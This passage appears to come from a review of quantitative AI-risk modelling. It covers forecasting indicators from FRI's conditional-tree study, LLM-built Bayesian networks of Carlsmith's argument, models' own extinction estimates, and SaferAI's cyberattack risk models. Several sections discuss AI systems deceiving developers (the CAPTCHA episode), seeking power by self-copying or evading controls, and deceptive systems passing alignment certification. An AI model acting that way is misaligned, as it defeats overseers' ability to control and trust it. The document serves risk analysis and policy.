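The writers compared these thresholds with existing restrictions. For instance, American laws that bar people with felony convictions from voting affect about 2.5% of the voting-age population. The writers dropped the interviewee's condition that society responds badly. The criteria also don't require the harm to be an accident, so the answer would be "yes" if a government deliberately used AI to stop 3% of its residents from travelling.

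The second question kept the condition that the response be poor. For the answer to be yes, AI systems would have to kill more than a million people within a year, without any human in control having intended it. Within two years, a panel of experts would also have to judge that the world's response had cut the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%.

The 24 interviews produced 75 questions in all, although the study's appendix marks 15 of them as never completed. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction at 1% or less, gave quick ratings of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. Eleven experts, all more worried, each rated a random few. This is how the two groups rated the three questions from the interview above:

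| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out, by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
| AI kills over a million, poor response, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
| No aligned AGI, by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

Multiplying the factors in a column does not give the risk if all three events happen, because the raters considered each event separately. A full tree needs a probability for every combination of outcomes. Seven of the superforecasters supplied these for four of the highest-scoring questions, giving 16 combinations, as in a conditional probability table with four yes-or-no parents. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

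### Measuring how informative a question is

McCaslin and colleagues needed a score that reflects both how much an answer would change someone's beliefs and how likely that answer is. They based it on the *log score*, a common measure of forecasting accuracy that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

Suppose someone's probability of extinction is q, and an event would change it to p. Once it has happened, the person thinks extinction has probability p, so the expected log score from keeping the old forecast is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Switching to the new forecast gives p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The expected gain from updating is the difference:

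gain = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The value of information is the average of the gain if the event happens and the gain if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each is:

value of information = P(event) × gain if it happens + P(no event) × gain if it does not

Someone who is already nearly certain can't gain much from any question, so this score would make every question look useless to a confident sceptic. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest value possible for that person, which is the gain from learning for certain whether extinction will happen:

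maximum = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The result is the *percentage of maximum*, the share of the person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

Suppose, for example, that a person puts extinction at 1% and thinks an event with a 20% chance would raise that to 3%. If the event does not happen, their estimate must fall to 0.5%, because 0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 1%. The gain is 0.0132 if the event happens and 0.0015 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.20 × 0.0132 + 0.80 × 0.0015, or about 0.0039. The question's score is 6.9% because that is the value's share of the maximum, 0.056.

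Suppose the same person considers a more dramatic event, which would raise the risk to 50% but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The gain if it happens is 1.61, more than a hundred times larger than before. But it almost certainly won't happen, in which case the risk falls only from 1% to 0.995%, so the question scores 0.29%. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, and the interviewers thought their technique may have encouraged this.

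A rare event can still score highly if much of a forecaster's total risk estimate depends on it. One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the 2030 lockout at 0.5%, but thought the lockout would raise the risk to 10%. The lockout path accounts for 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the total, and the question scores 25%.

The score measures how much the answer to a question would change a forecast, but that change may not affect any decision. The score also doesn't depend on when the answer arrives. Forecasters would learn a lot from finding out in 2050 that AI had killed a million people, but governments would want information about the risk sooner.

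### Which questions moved whom

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions due after 2030, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

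The top interview question, on AI killing over a million people, scored 6.34%, so it would leave about 94% of the superforecasters' uncertainty in place. The best platform question, which scored 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Questions about AI-made films and about language models beating chess grandmasters scored roughly zero.

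Part of this advantage may come from filtering. McCaslin and colleagues chose most of the interview questions for their high ratings in the quick round, but the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, they included two interview questions drawn at random from the lower half of the ratings. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, much like the platform questions. So the interviews produced some unusually informative questions, but the researchers still had to pick them out from the rest.

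The experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, found different questions informative. The table gives percentages of maximum.

| Question | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million, poor response | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
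| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens look feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Heavy spending on AI, alignment looks hard, little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches graduate students in an exam (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI makes purchases by itself | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

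The superforecasters mostly favoured questions about visible harm, while the experts favoured questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. The groups differ most over the absence of an aligned AGI by 2070, which would lead the experts to raise their estimate of the risk and the superforecasters to lower theirs slightly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built an AGI of any kind. Splitting the question in two, first whether an AGI exists and then whether it is aligned, would show whether the groups disagree about anything besides how to interpret the original question.

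The experts also expected to learn little soon. Their questions for 2050 to 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030, a statistically significant difference. If the experts are right, the near-term indicators that governments can watch will do very little to settle the argument.

Some results are hard to interpret. The experts would raise their estimate from 17% to about 32% if AI locked many people out of ordinary life by 2030. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why such a warning would not make people safer by prompting them to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that this kind of harm might not provoke a strong reaction. In another of its studies, a largely overlapping group said that warning shots involving mass deaths or heavy damage would lower their estimate.

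Both answers could be right, because a warning shot has two effects on a forecast. It is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises the estimate, and it may cause a response, which lowers it. The original interviewee had separated these effects by specifying a bad response, but the question writers removed that condition.

### How much depends on one person

The superforecasters' top question for 2030 ranks first because one person scored it at 25%. Without that person, its average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The other seven would not, on average, have changed their estimates if the lockout happened.

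That 25% depends on a judgement nobody can make precisely. If the same person had said that the lockout would raise the risk of extinction to 1% instead of 10%, the score would have been 0.9%. In the quick round, when the raters spent about a minute on each question, this person's answers had given a score of 1.8%.

The other superforecasters were not much more consistent between rounds. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's scores in the quick round and the longer one was only 0.03. Every rater gave the deep-learning revenue question zero in the quick round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer round. Scores for the later questions were much more stable overall, mainly because one question scored far above the rest both times. Some of the changes in scores may be reasonable, since the rounds were two months apart and the writers had reworded a few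 questions.

McCaslin and colleagues average the scores in a way that lets one person dominate, arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is possible, but eight people are too few to show whether an outlier reflects a faction or a mistake. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group. The ninefold advantage over platform questions is more robust, since the 2030 interview questions are still more than six times as informative as the platform ones when the 25% score is left out.

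Two other questions do better when the outliers get less weight. The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI ranked first most often when McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the superforecasters' answers. The question about pathogens had the broadest support among questions for 2030, although its criteria don't mention AI. It requires 60% of a panel of biologists to agree that a pathogen capable of threatening extinction is possible within 70 years, and 30% to agree that someone could make one for under $5 million.

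The comparison between the groups is also hard to interpret because all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical. The superforecasters might care less about alignment questions because they are sceptics, or because they are generalists who have not worked on alignment. Separating these explanations would require sceptical experts and worried superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split between worried and sceptical participants, but this is not independent confirmation, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both studies.

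No one knows whether people can forecast their own changes of mind. Many raters at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, for example by rating the event and extinction together as more likely than extinction overall. The survey software caught these errors but could not check whether a consistent answer was a good one. Between the main survey and the later one on combinations, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction rose from 1% to 4.2% and another's from 0.1% to 0.4%. Events in the intervening months may have caused these increases, or thinking through 16 scenarios may have.

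### The indicators in late 2026

FRI posted the extinction question and four of the indicators for public forecasting on Manifold and in the Metaculus series *Conditional Trees* (2024). Few people have answered, and the available forecasts date from different months, so they are at best a rough guide.

**Deep-learning revenue.** The study's superforecasters gave a 33% chance that revenue from deep learning would double every two years between 2023 and 2030, and the experts gave 17%. In November 2025, 29 forecasters on Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years* (2024) put the chance at 40%, up 20 points in a week. Three traders on Manifold's question of the same name had put it at 25% in April 2025.

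Doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year. AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster, with a trend of tripling each year according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) counted $100 billion in annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year.

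Those figures do not settle the question, because the study's criteria require revenue from deep learning as a whole to at least double over *each* two-year period from 2023 to 2030, according to at least one of four named market-research firms. The question therefore cannot resolve "yes" before 2030, but a single slow period would be enough to resolve it "no". The companies' growth makes a "yes" more plausible than it looked in 2023, but the research firms may define the market differently, and the pace gets harder to sustain as the total grows.

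In the study, the superforecasters put the probability of a power-seeking AI being shut down at 38%, and the experts put it at 54%. Later forecasts are higher. Twelve people gave 70% on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down…* in October 2024, and eight traders gave 66% on Manifold's version in May 2025.

A "yes" requires two things to happen. First, an AI that cost at least $5 million to develop must do something on a list that includes hacking, spreading copies of itself, getting around its developers' controls and trying to manipulate people into acting for it. The list is broad enough that the CAPTCHA deception described earlier might qualify, depending on how much independence "autonomously" requires. Second, the developers must then try to disable or destroy the system. Retraining it, adding a filter or restricting its users would not be enough.

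The answer therefore depends mainly on the second part, which makes a "no" ambiguous. The answer is "no" if AI systems never seek power, and also if they do and their developers keep them running. The experts would cut their estimate of extinction by about 40% after a "no", which makes sense only in the first case. A "yes" can be ambiguous too. The criteria require the shutdown to come after the behaviour but don't require the behaviour to have caused it, so on a literal reading a company could trigger a "yes" by retiring an old model for commercial reasons. The full titles on Metaculus and Manifold ask about a shutdown "due to" such behaviour, which suggests that FRI did not intend this.

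**Locking people out.** In January 2025, sixteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* gave a combined estimate of 7.9%, half the superforecasters' figure. Manifold's version, with five traders, was at 34% in December 2025, close to the experts' 37%. An event counts only if automated decisions about accounts, benefits or travel affect a large share of a country's people for months, and if someone establishes that the AI was responsible rather than the officials who used it.

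**Deception.** Another of the study's questions for 2030 is about an AI deceiving its developers or users. In FRI's short summary, experts conclude that this has happened after a costly incident. The full criteria are much weaker and require only that a leading company publicly report deceptive behavior by one of its most advanced systems. OpenAI arguably did this in March 2023, when it included the CAPTCHA episode in its report on GPT-4. Yet in July 2023 the superforecasters put the chance of a "yes" at 32% and the experts put it at 66%. They may have been answering the summary, or reading "deceptive" more strictly. Either way, their scores for this question probably don't measure the value of learning how it would resolve under the full criteria.

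The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AI would kill more than a million people *and* that the response would be poor. For the public version of the question, 34 forecasters on Metaculus estimated only the chance of a poor response if those deaths occur, and put it at 80%. The two numbers are compatible because the first is a joint probability and the second is conditional on the deaths.

In another market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events…*, traders forecast extinction given each answer. In May 2026 its prices were:

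| Indicator | Extinction if yes | Extinction if no |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 45% | 13% |
| AI locks many people out | 34% | 8% |

These prices are consistent only in an extreme case. The overall risk of extinction must lie between the two numbers in each row, so it is between 5% and 13% by the first row and between 13% and 45% by the second. Only 13% fits both, and it would require certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that developers will never shut down a power-seeking AI. Only two people had traded, so the prices are weak evidence of informed opinion. But they do show how easily separate conditional forecasts can conflict without a consistency check like the one in the study's software.

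The extinction question, which lbiii posted on Metaculus in 2024, had 44 forecasters in January 2025. Their median was 1% and their mean was 19.1%, so a minority must have given very high answers. By October 2025, the question had 76 forecasters and a median of 2%. The incentives favour low answers, since nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast of extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment on a similar question that the best strategy is to enter the lowest probability allowed, and warns that some forecasters seem to take this advice seriously.

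A better test will be possible from 2030, when the first group of questions resolves. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people for new estimates, to see whether they have changed their minds as much as they predicted.

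## Networks extracted from texts by language models

Interviewing experts and writing precise questions take a lot of time, as did building the MTAIR team's map by hand. Meyer's 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a prototype that uses language models such as GPT-4 and Claude to turn a written argument about AI risk into a Bayesian network within minutes. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that the manual approach takes 200 to 400 expert-hours per model.

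### From prose to a network

AMTAIR extracts the structure of an argument before adding probabilities, so that a person can correct the structure first. It has five steps:

1. A language model lists the variables in the text, their possible values and which ones influence which. Its instructions are to reveal the author's own causal model without evaluating or improving it.
2. The language model writes the result in a version of *ArgDown*, a notation for mapping arguments, with causes indented beneath their effects.
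3. A program reads the indentation, identifies each node's parents and generates questions about the probabilities.
4. A language model answers the questions. Meyer calls the notation with these numbers added *BayesDown*.
5. Standard software builds and draws the network, and users can then query it.

In ordinary ArgDown, an indented line supports or opposes the claim above it. Meyer changed the indentation to represent causation instead. This works for describing how a catastrophe unfolds, but not for arguments from evidence, such as the MTAIR map's argument from human evolution. A language model limited to recording causes must either omit such evidence or misrepresent it.

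Meyer first tested AMTAIR on three sentences about a lawn: rain makes the grass wet, a sprinkler does too, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The network needs seven probabilities, but AMTAIR generates 18 questions, because it covers "true" and "false" separately and includes overall probabilities that can be calculated from the others.

The three sentences contain no numbers. The finished network gives rain a 20% chance and turns "usually don't" into a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs in the rain. Nearly all its numbers match a common textbook version of the example, so they probably came from there. The network also lists overall probabilities of 32% for wet grass and 45% for the sprinkler, but its own tables imply roughly the reverse.

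### Carlsmith's argument in 23 nodes

In the chapter *AMTAIR*, Meyer applies the system to Carlsmith's report. His six premises become 23 nodes joined by 29 arrows, and the program generates more than 100 questions about their probabilities. The additional nodes represent factors that Carlsmith discusses in prose, such as whether an AI deceives people. For example, the decision to deploy a possibly misaligned system has two parents:

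| Incentives to build | AI deceives people? | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

The pattern is plausible, but these numbers are not Carlsmith's. His chain follows only the branch where incentives are strong, so it does not require the two lower rows.

The end of the network contains an error. The network puts the overall probability that humanity is disempowered at 20.8%, and the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. These imply a 19.8% risk of catastrophe, but the network lists 5%. The 20.8% is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40), none of which involves an AI doing serious damage. The language model seems to have attached this product to the wrong node.

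The extracted network also makes disempowerment certain once power-seeking reaches a sufficient scale, whereas Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gives the premise about disempowerment a probability of 40%. The translation could be fair if "sufficient scale" already included the 40%, but then the overall probability of disempowerment should be 5.4%, the product of the probabilities of the first five premises.

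A user could easily miss the mistake because the code that draws the network labels each node with its listed probability instead of calculating one from the tables. The label on "existential catastrophe" would therefore show Carlsmith's familiar 5%. Redundant numbers are useful only if the program compares them, and Meyer leaves detecting conflicts between them to a future version.

### Stated numbers and invented ones

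Meyer reports that the language model used Carlsmith's own estimates where it could and inferred "reasonable values" elsewhere. Anyone can check the numbers taken from Carlsmith against his text, but the inferred values are the model's estimates of what he would have said, or of what is true.

The instructions for the probability step blur this distinction. They call for the language model to "estimate" each probability, and include the questions and the extracted structure but not the source text. Unless the text is still available from the previous step, the model can give Carlsmith's figures only if it learned them in training. That might work for a famous report but would fail for a new one.

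If a probability is still missing, AMTAIR fills it in with the value that assumes the least, which is 50% for a yes-or-no variable. Meyer calls this conservative, but it can change the result drastically. For example, if disempowerment has its correct probability of 5.4% but the chance of an existential catastrophe *without* disempowerment is missing, filling in 50% raises the total risk from about 5% to 52%.

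BayesDown has no equivalent of Pilditch's colour-coding, so a stated 65% and an invented 65% look the same.

People make such mistakes too. Meyer's summary of Carlsmith's argument, in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, gives transformative AI an 80% chance this century, whereas Carlsmith gave APS systems a 65% chance by 2070. The six numbers in the summary multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter reports 5%.

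### How accurate is the extraction?

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who are both experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, separately converted Carlsmith's report and a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen into networks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper examines how existing and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk, for example by worsening arms races. The conversion took each person four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes.

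An appendix to the thesis, *The Validation Frontier*, reports these results:

| | Agreement between the two people | AMTAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 85% of the main causal links and 70% of nodes | F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Probabilities | Correlation of about 0.6 | Within 15 percentage points of expert estimates in 70% of cases |

An *F1 score* combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the system extracted. A perfect score is 1. The reported score is for well-structured arguments, but performance fell by about 20% on informal blog posts.

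These figures are weak evidence, because the appendix doesn't report how many texts or probabilities they cover. The main chapter calls comprehensive validation "future work" and describes what tests "would likely reveal". It also suggests that a structural accuracy of 70% to 80%, about what the appendix reports, would be enough for practical use.

Errors of 15 points also compound when probabilities are multiplied in a chain. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by 15 points gives a product of 0.8%, and raising them all by 15 points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 18%. Both sets of probabilities would pass the test. A better test would report stated and inferred numbers separately, since the system should copy stated numbers exactly.

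There may be no single correct answer for the others. The two people's estimates for the second paper differed by up to 30 points, and its statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%. Readers can also disagree about structure. In one of Meyer's examples, a short passage about power-seeking AI can be read as describing either a simple chain or several separate causes.

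The typical errors occur where a text relies on the reader to fill something in:

- **Unstated assumptions:** an author writes about "alignment" without explaining it, or leaves out a premise that specialists share.
- **Nested conditions:** a sentence says that deployment might be safe if alignment succeeds, which is unlikely without a breakthrough, and if checks are reliable.
- **Vague quantities:** "significant" may mean 10% in one passage and 60% in another.
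- **Distant references:** "this approach" could refer to any of several approaches described paragraphs earlier.

The system can also find two claims and miss the connection between them. For example, it may extract one claim about alignment methods and another about commercial pressure, but miss the passage's argument that this pressure could defeat technically sound methods.

Meyer found that such failures often point to ambiguities in the source. Extracting a network from the same text several times could therefore help an author find passages that need rewriting. Newer language models may make fewer of these errors than the 2025 models did, but they can't recover a number the author never gave.

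### Testing a policy on the network

To illustrate a query, Meyer considers a law that requires developers to show that a system is aligned before deploying it. In the example, the law reduces the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

The 70% that Meyer attributes to Carlsmith's original model is not one of Carlsmith's six probabilities, but it matches the overall probability of deployment that the language model supplied. Meyer also assumes, by analogy with other regulations, that certification would be 80% to 90% effective. If certification blocked that share of deployments, the 70% would fall to between 7% and 14%, a little lower than the range in the example.

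A more serious problem is that the query omits deception, although the network has a node for it. Deceptive systems are the misaligned systems most likely to pass a test of alignment. Suppose that incentives are strong and a fifth of misaligned systems are deceptive. The table above then gives a 78% chance of deployment. If certification blocked 90% of these deployments, whether or not the system was deceptive, the chance would fall to 8%. If it blocked 90% of the deployments of non-deceptive systems and none of the deceptive ones, the chance would be 24%, and three-quarters of the systems deployed would be deceptive.

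Meyer also hoped to update the networks automatically with forecasts from sites such as Metaculus, which requires matching each forecasting question to the right node. This is difficult even for the final outcome, because the Metaculus question on extinction is narrower than catastrophe as Carlsmith defines it.

Microsoft's Claimify (2025) automates part of the process by extracting verifiable claims, but Meyer notes that preserving an argument's structure remains hard.

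### Asking 241 models for one number

A simpler way to use language models is to ask them for the final probability. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also gave a 90% interval, chose the most likely cause from four options and wrote a short explanation. The models had no web access, and Kauk asked each one five times at every reasoning setting it offered.

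| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The table uses each model's average over five runs, which makes the models look more consistent than they are. Almost half of the variation in individual answers came from the same model answering differently at the same setting.

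More capable models seem to give higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough measure of capability and found that the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (small units of text) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models did not give higher estimates after adjustment for price and other factors, but their estimates were closer together. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the intervals. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of answers.

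The link with price might mean that capable models understand the risk better. They might also remember more of what people have written about it, or have been trained differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models that were not trained on published ones.

### Why the agreement is weak evidence

Nearly all of the 241 answers were about 10%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if 241 people had studied the question separately. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included published surveys and forecasts, and developers then trained them in similar ways, so all the answers have common causes. At least 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

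A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as informative as this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average of the 241 models' answers is about as precise as an average of ten independent estimates if the correlation between the models' errors is 0.1, and about as precise as an average of two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the real correlation, and it can't be estimated from the narrow spread of answers, because an error that all the models share moves every answer by the same amount.

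In Meyer's network, a reader can trace the 20.8% to the node that is wrong, correct it and recalculate the risk. A language model's direct answer of 10% comes with no table to correct, and the model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the number. Two models could both output 10% for opposite reasons, as Wallace and the software engineer did with their 2%.

Asking language models about each premise separately would show whether their answers agree on each one, but it would not make those answers independent. Some risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks use language models as estimators in this way. If a language model supplies most of the probabilities in a network, the result is still that model's estimate, in a form that people can check.

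## Bayesian networks of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Nearly every number in the existential-risk models so far is a judgement by a person or a language model. Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks can also use records of real attacks and AI systems' scores on hacking tests. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few such models exist and offers one for worms that destroy data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) present the largest set, nine models from the research organization SaferAI, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

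### From test scores to damage

SaferAI first combined types of attacker, target and method into possible scenarios. It dropped combinations that were unrealistic, duplicated others or gave AI little chance to help, and kept nine. They range from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a leading state's best unit stealing weapons designs. Each model estimates average annual damage in dollars:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

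To estimate the chance of success, SaferAI divided each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the model multiplies the stages' probabilities, each conditional on the stage before.

Conditioning each stage only on the previous one can understate an attack's chance of success, although Murray and colleagues argue that it is enough because failure at any stage ends the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all targets have weak defences and half have strong ones, and that each of ten stages works 90% of the time against weak defences and 30% against strong ones. The true chance of success is 17%, but conditioning only on the previous stage gives 4.5%, because it ignores that a long run of successes is much better evidence of weak defences than one success is. The problem disappears if the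 question is worded so that the experts imagine an attack in which every earlier stage has worked.

SaferAI then estimated every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. It drew on police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases. A specialist reviewed each model. The records are incomplete because attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

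The model uses two benchmarks to relate these baselines to AI capability. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws, which SaferAI ranked with the help of language models. Each benchmark has a node in the network whose value is the hardest task the AI can complete. The model assumes that the AI can also complete every easier task.

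Real systems don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench system SaferAI knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then summed the ranks from 1 upward, stopping at 14 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105) because adding 15 would have exceeded 113. It therefore modelled the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although the system had failed 12 of them and solved three much harder ones.

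Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how each factor would change as AI solved harder tasks. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range. They revised their answers after a discussion led by superforecasters. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms alone required 50 sets of estimates from each specialist. For the other scenarios, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

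Finally, SaferAI sampled the network many times. Each run took all its inputs from the same specialist, real or simulated, so unlike Bates's simulation, it never combined one specialist's pessimistic estimates with another's optimistic ones.

### The estimated increase in harm

Expected damage with the AI systems of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. It was higher still in a hypothetical case in which AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

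In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI seemed to *reduce* the damage. The simulated specialists argued that current tools could mislead or slow down capable attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which can lower an average by itself. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average as (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6. Suppose the baseline runs from 10 to 150 attackers, with 20 most likely, for an average of 40. If a simulated specialist raises the most likely number to 25 but gives a range of 15 to 45, the average falls to 27, which lowers the estimated risk by a third.

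No single factor explains the increases across scenarios. SaferAI measured each factor's share of the increase by the logarithm of its change, because the factors multiply. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers, made success 1.5 times as likely and raised the damage per success by 10%, total damage would be 3.3 times higher. The number of attackers would account for 58% of the increase, the chance of success for 34% and the damage per success for 8%. In SaferAI's results, attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor.

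All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total damage. The human specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. The calculated uncertainty leaves out some important unknowns, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people and the models don't include defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks.

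### Human and simulated specialists

In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human specialists' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success were all 70% lower, total damage would be 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the increase in total damage estimated by the human specialists was sometimes more than ten times as large as the increase estimated by the simulated specialists.

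The simulated specialists also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same language model. They sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could solve the easier ones too.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models are cheap enough to use widely in risk assessment and fast enough to keep up with changing threats. Other researchers have found that the models' estimates correlate strongly with human estimates or known answers. But estimates that were always a tenth of the true value would still correlate perfectly with it. Regulators would need the size of the estimates to be right, as well as their order, to set a limit on annual damage.

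### Benchmarks that go out of date

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%, the figure SaferAI used as the state of the art. For BountyBench, SaferAI had to use an older system's score because the public leaderboard did not yet include newer models.

A more recent example came from a reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, who thought the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview revealed little about its potential impact. A SaferAI researcher agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and said the team was adding other evidence, such as incident reports and tests on simulated networks. The hypothetical case of fully solved benchmarks is probably now a better guide to current systems than the October 2025 case. But once an AI solves every task, the benchmark node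 can't reflect further improvement.

The same reader asked why SaferAI didn't show specialists a full description of an AI system and ask them to estimate the annual damage directly. The researcher replied that specialists find narrow questions easier, but conceded that multiplying the answers might cancel out the benefit. The reader's strongest point was that the multiplication ignores how profitable attacks attract more attackers and how heavy losses make companies spend more on defence. Someone estimating the total can allow for both effects, whereas SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent. SaferAI could link the factors, but specialists would then have to estimate the strength of each link. The researcher hoped eventually to ask for both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed ones.

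*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates link test results directly to harm, but they don't show which steps toward causing an epidemic the experts expect AI to make easier.

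### Turning a safety threshold into a probability

AI companies publish capability thresholds at which they promise to add safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) criticizes many of these thresholds for relying on vague words such as "meaningful" and treating risk as binary. It proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that AI has pushed the risk past an intolerable level.

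Their sample threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods enough to outpace defenders, or suddenly transforms the threat. They make this measurable by dividing it into smaller variables, with phishing as the example. One node represents the AI's command of language, another represents email filtering, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Other nodes could cover how well attackers personalize messages, how much they automate and how many messages they send. The evidence could come from AI tests, incident records and studies of employees.

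A test result changes the probability of the ability it measures, and the network carries that change through to the outcome. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new AI writes phishing messages as well as an expert. An AI that can do so passes a certain test 90% of the time, and one that can't passes 20% of the time. If the new AI passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 75%:

0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

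Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-written messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. If a filter stops half of the messages and those rates apply to the rest, the chance that an employee clicks rises from 14% before the test to 22% after it, which would exceed a 20% threshold for requiring action. If a better filter stopped 70% of the messages, the chance after the test would be 13%. A threshold based only on the AI's ability would not reflect this difference.

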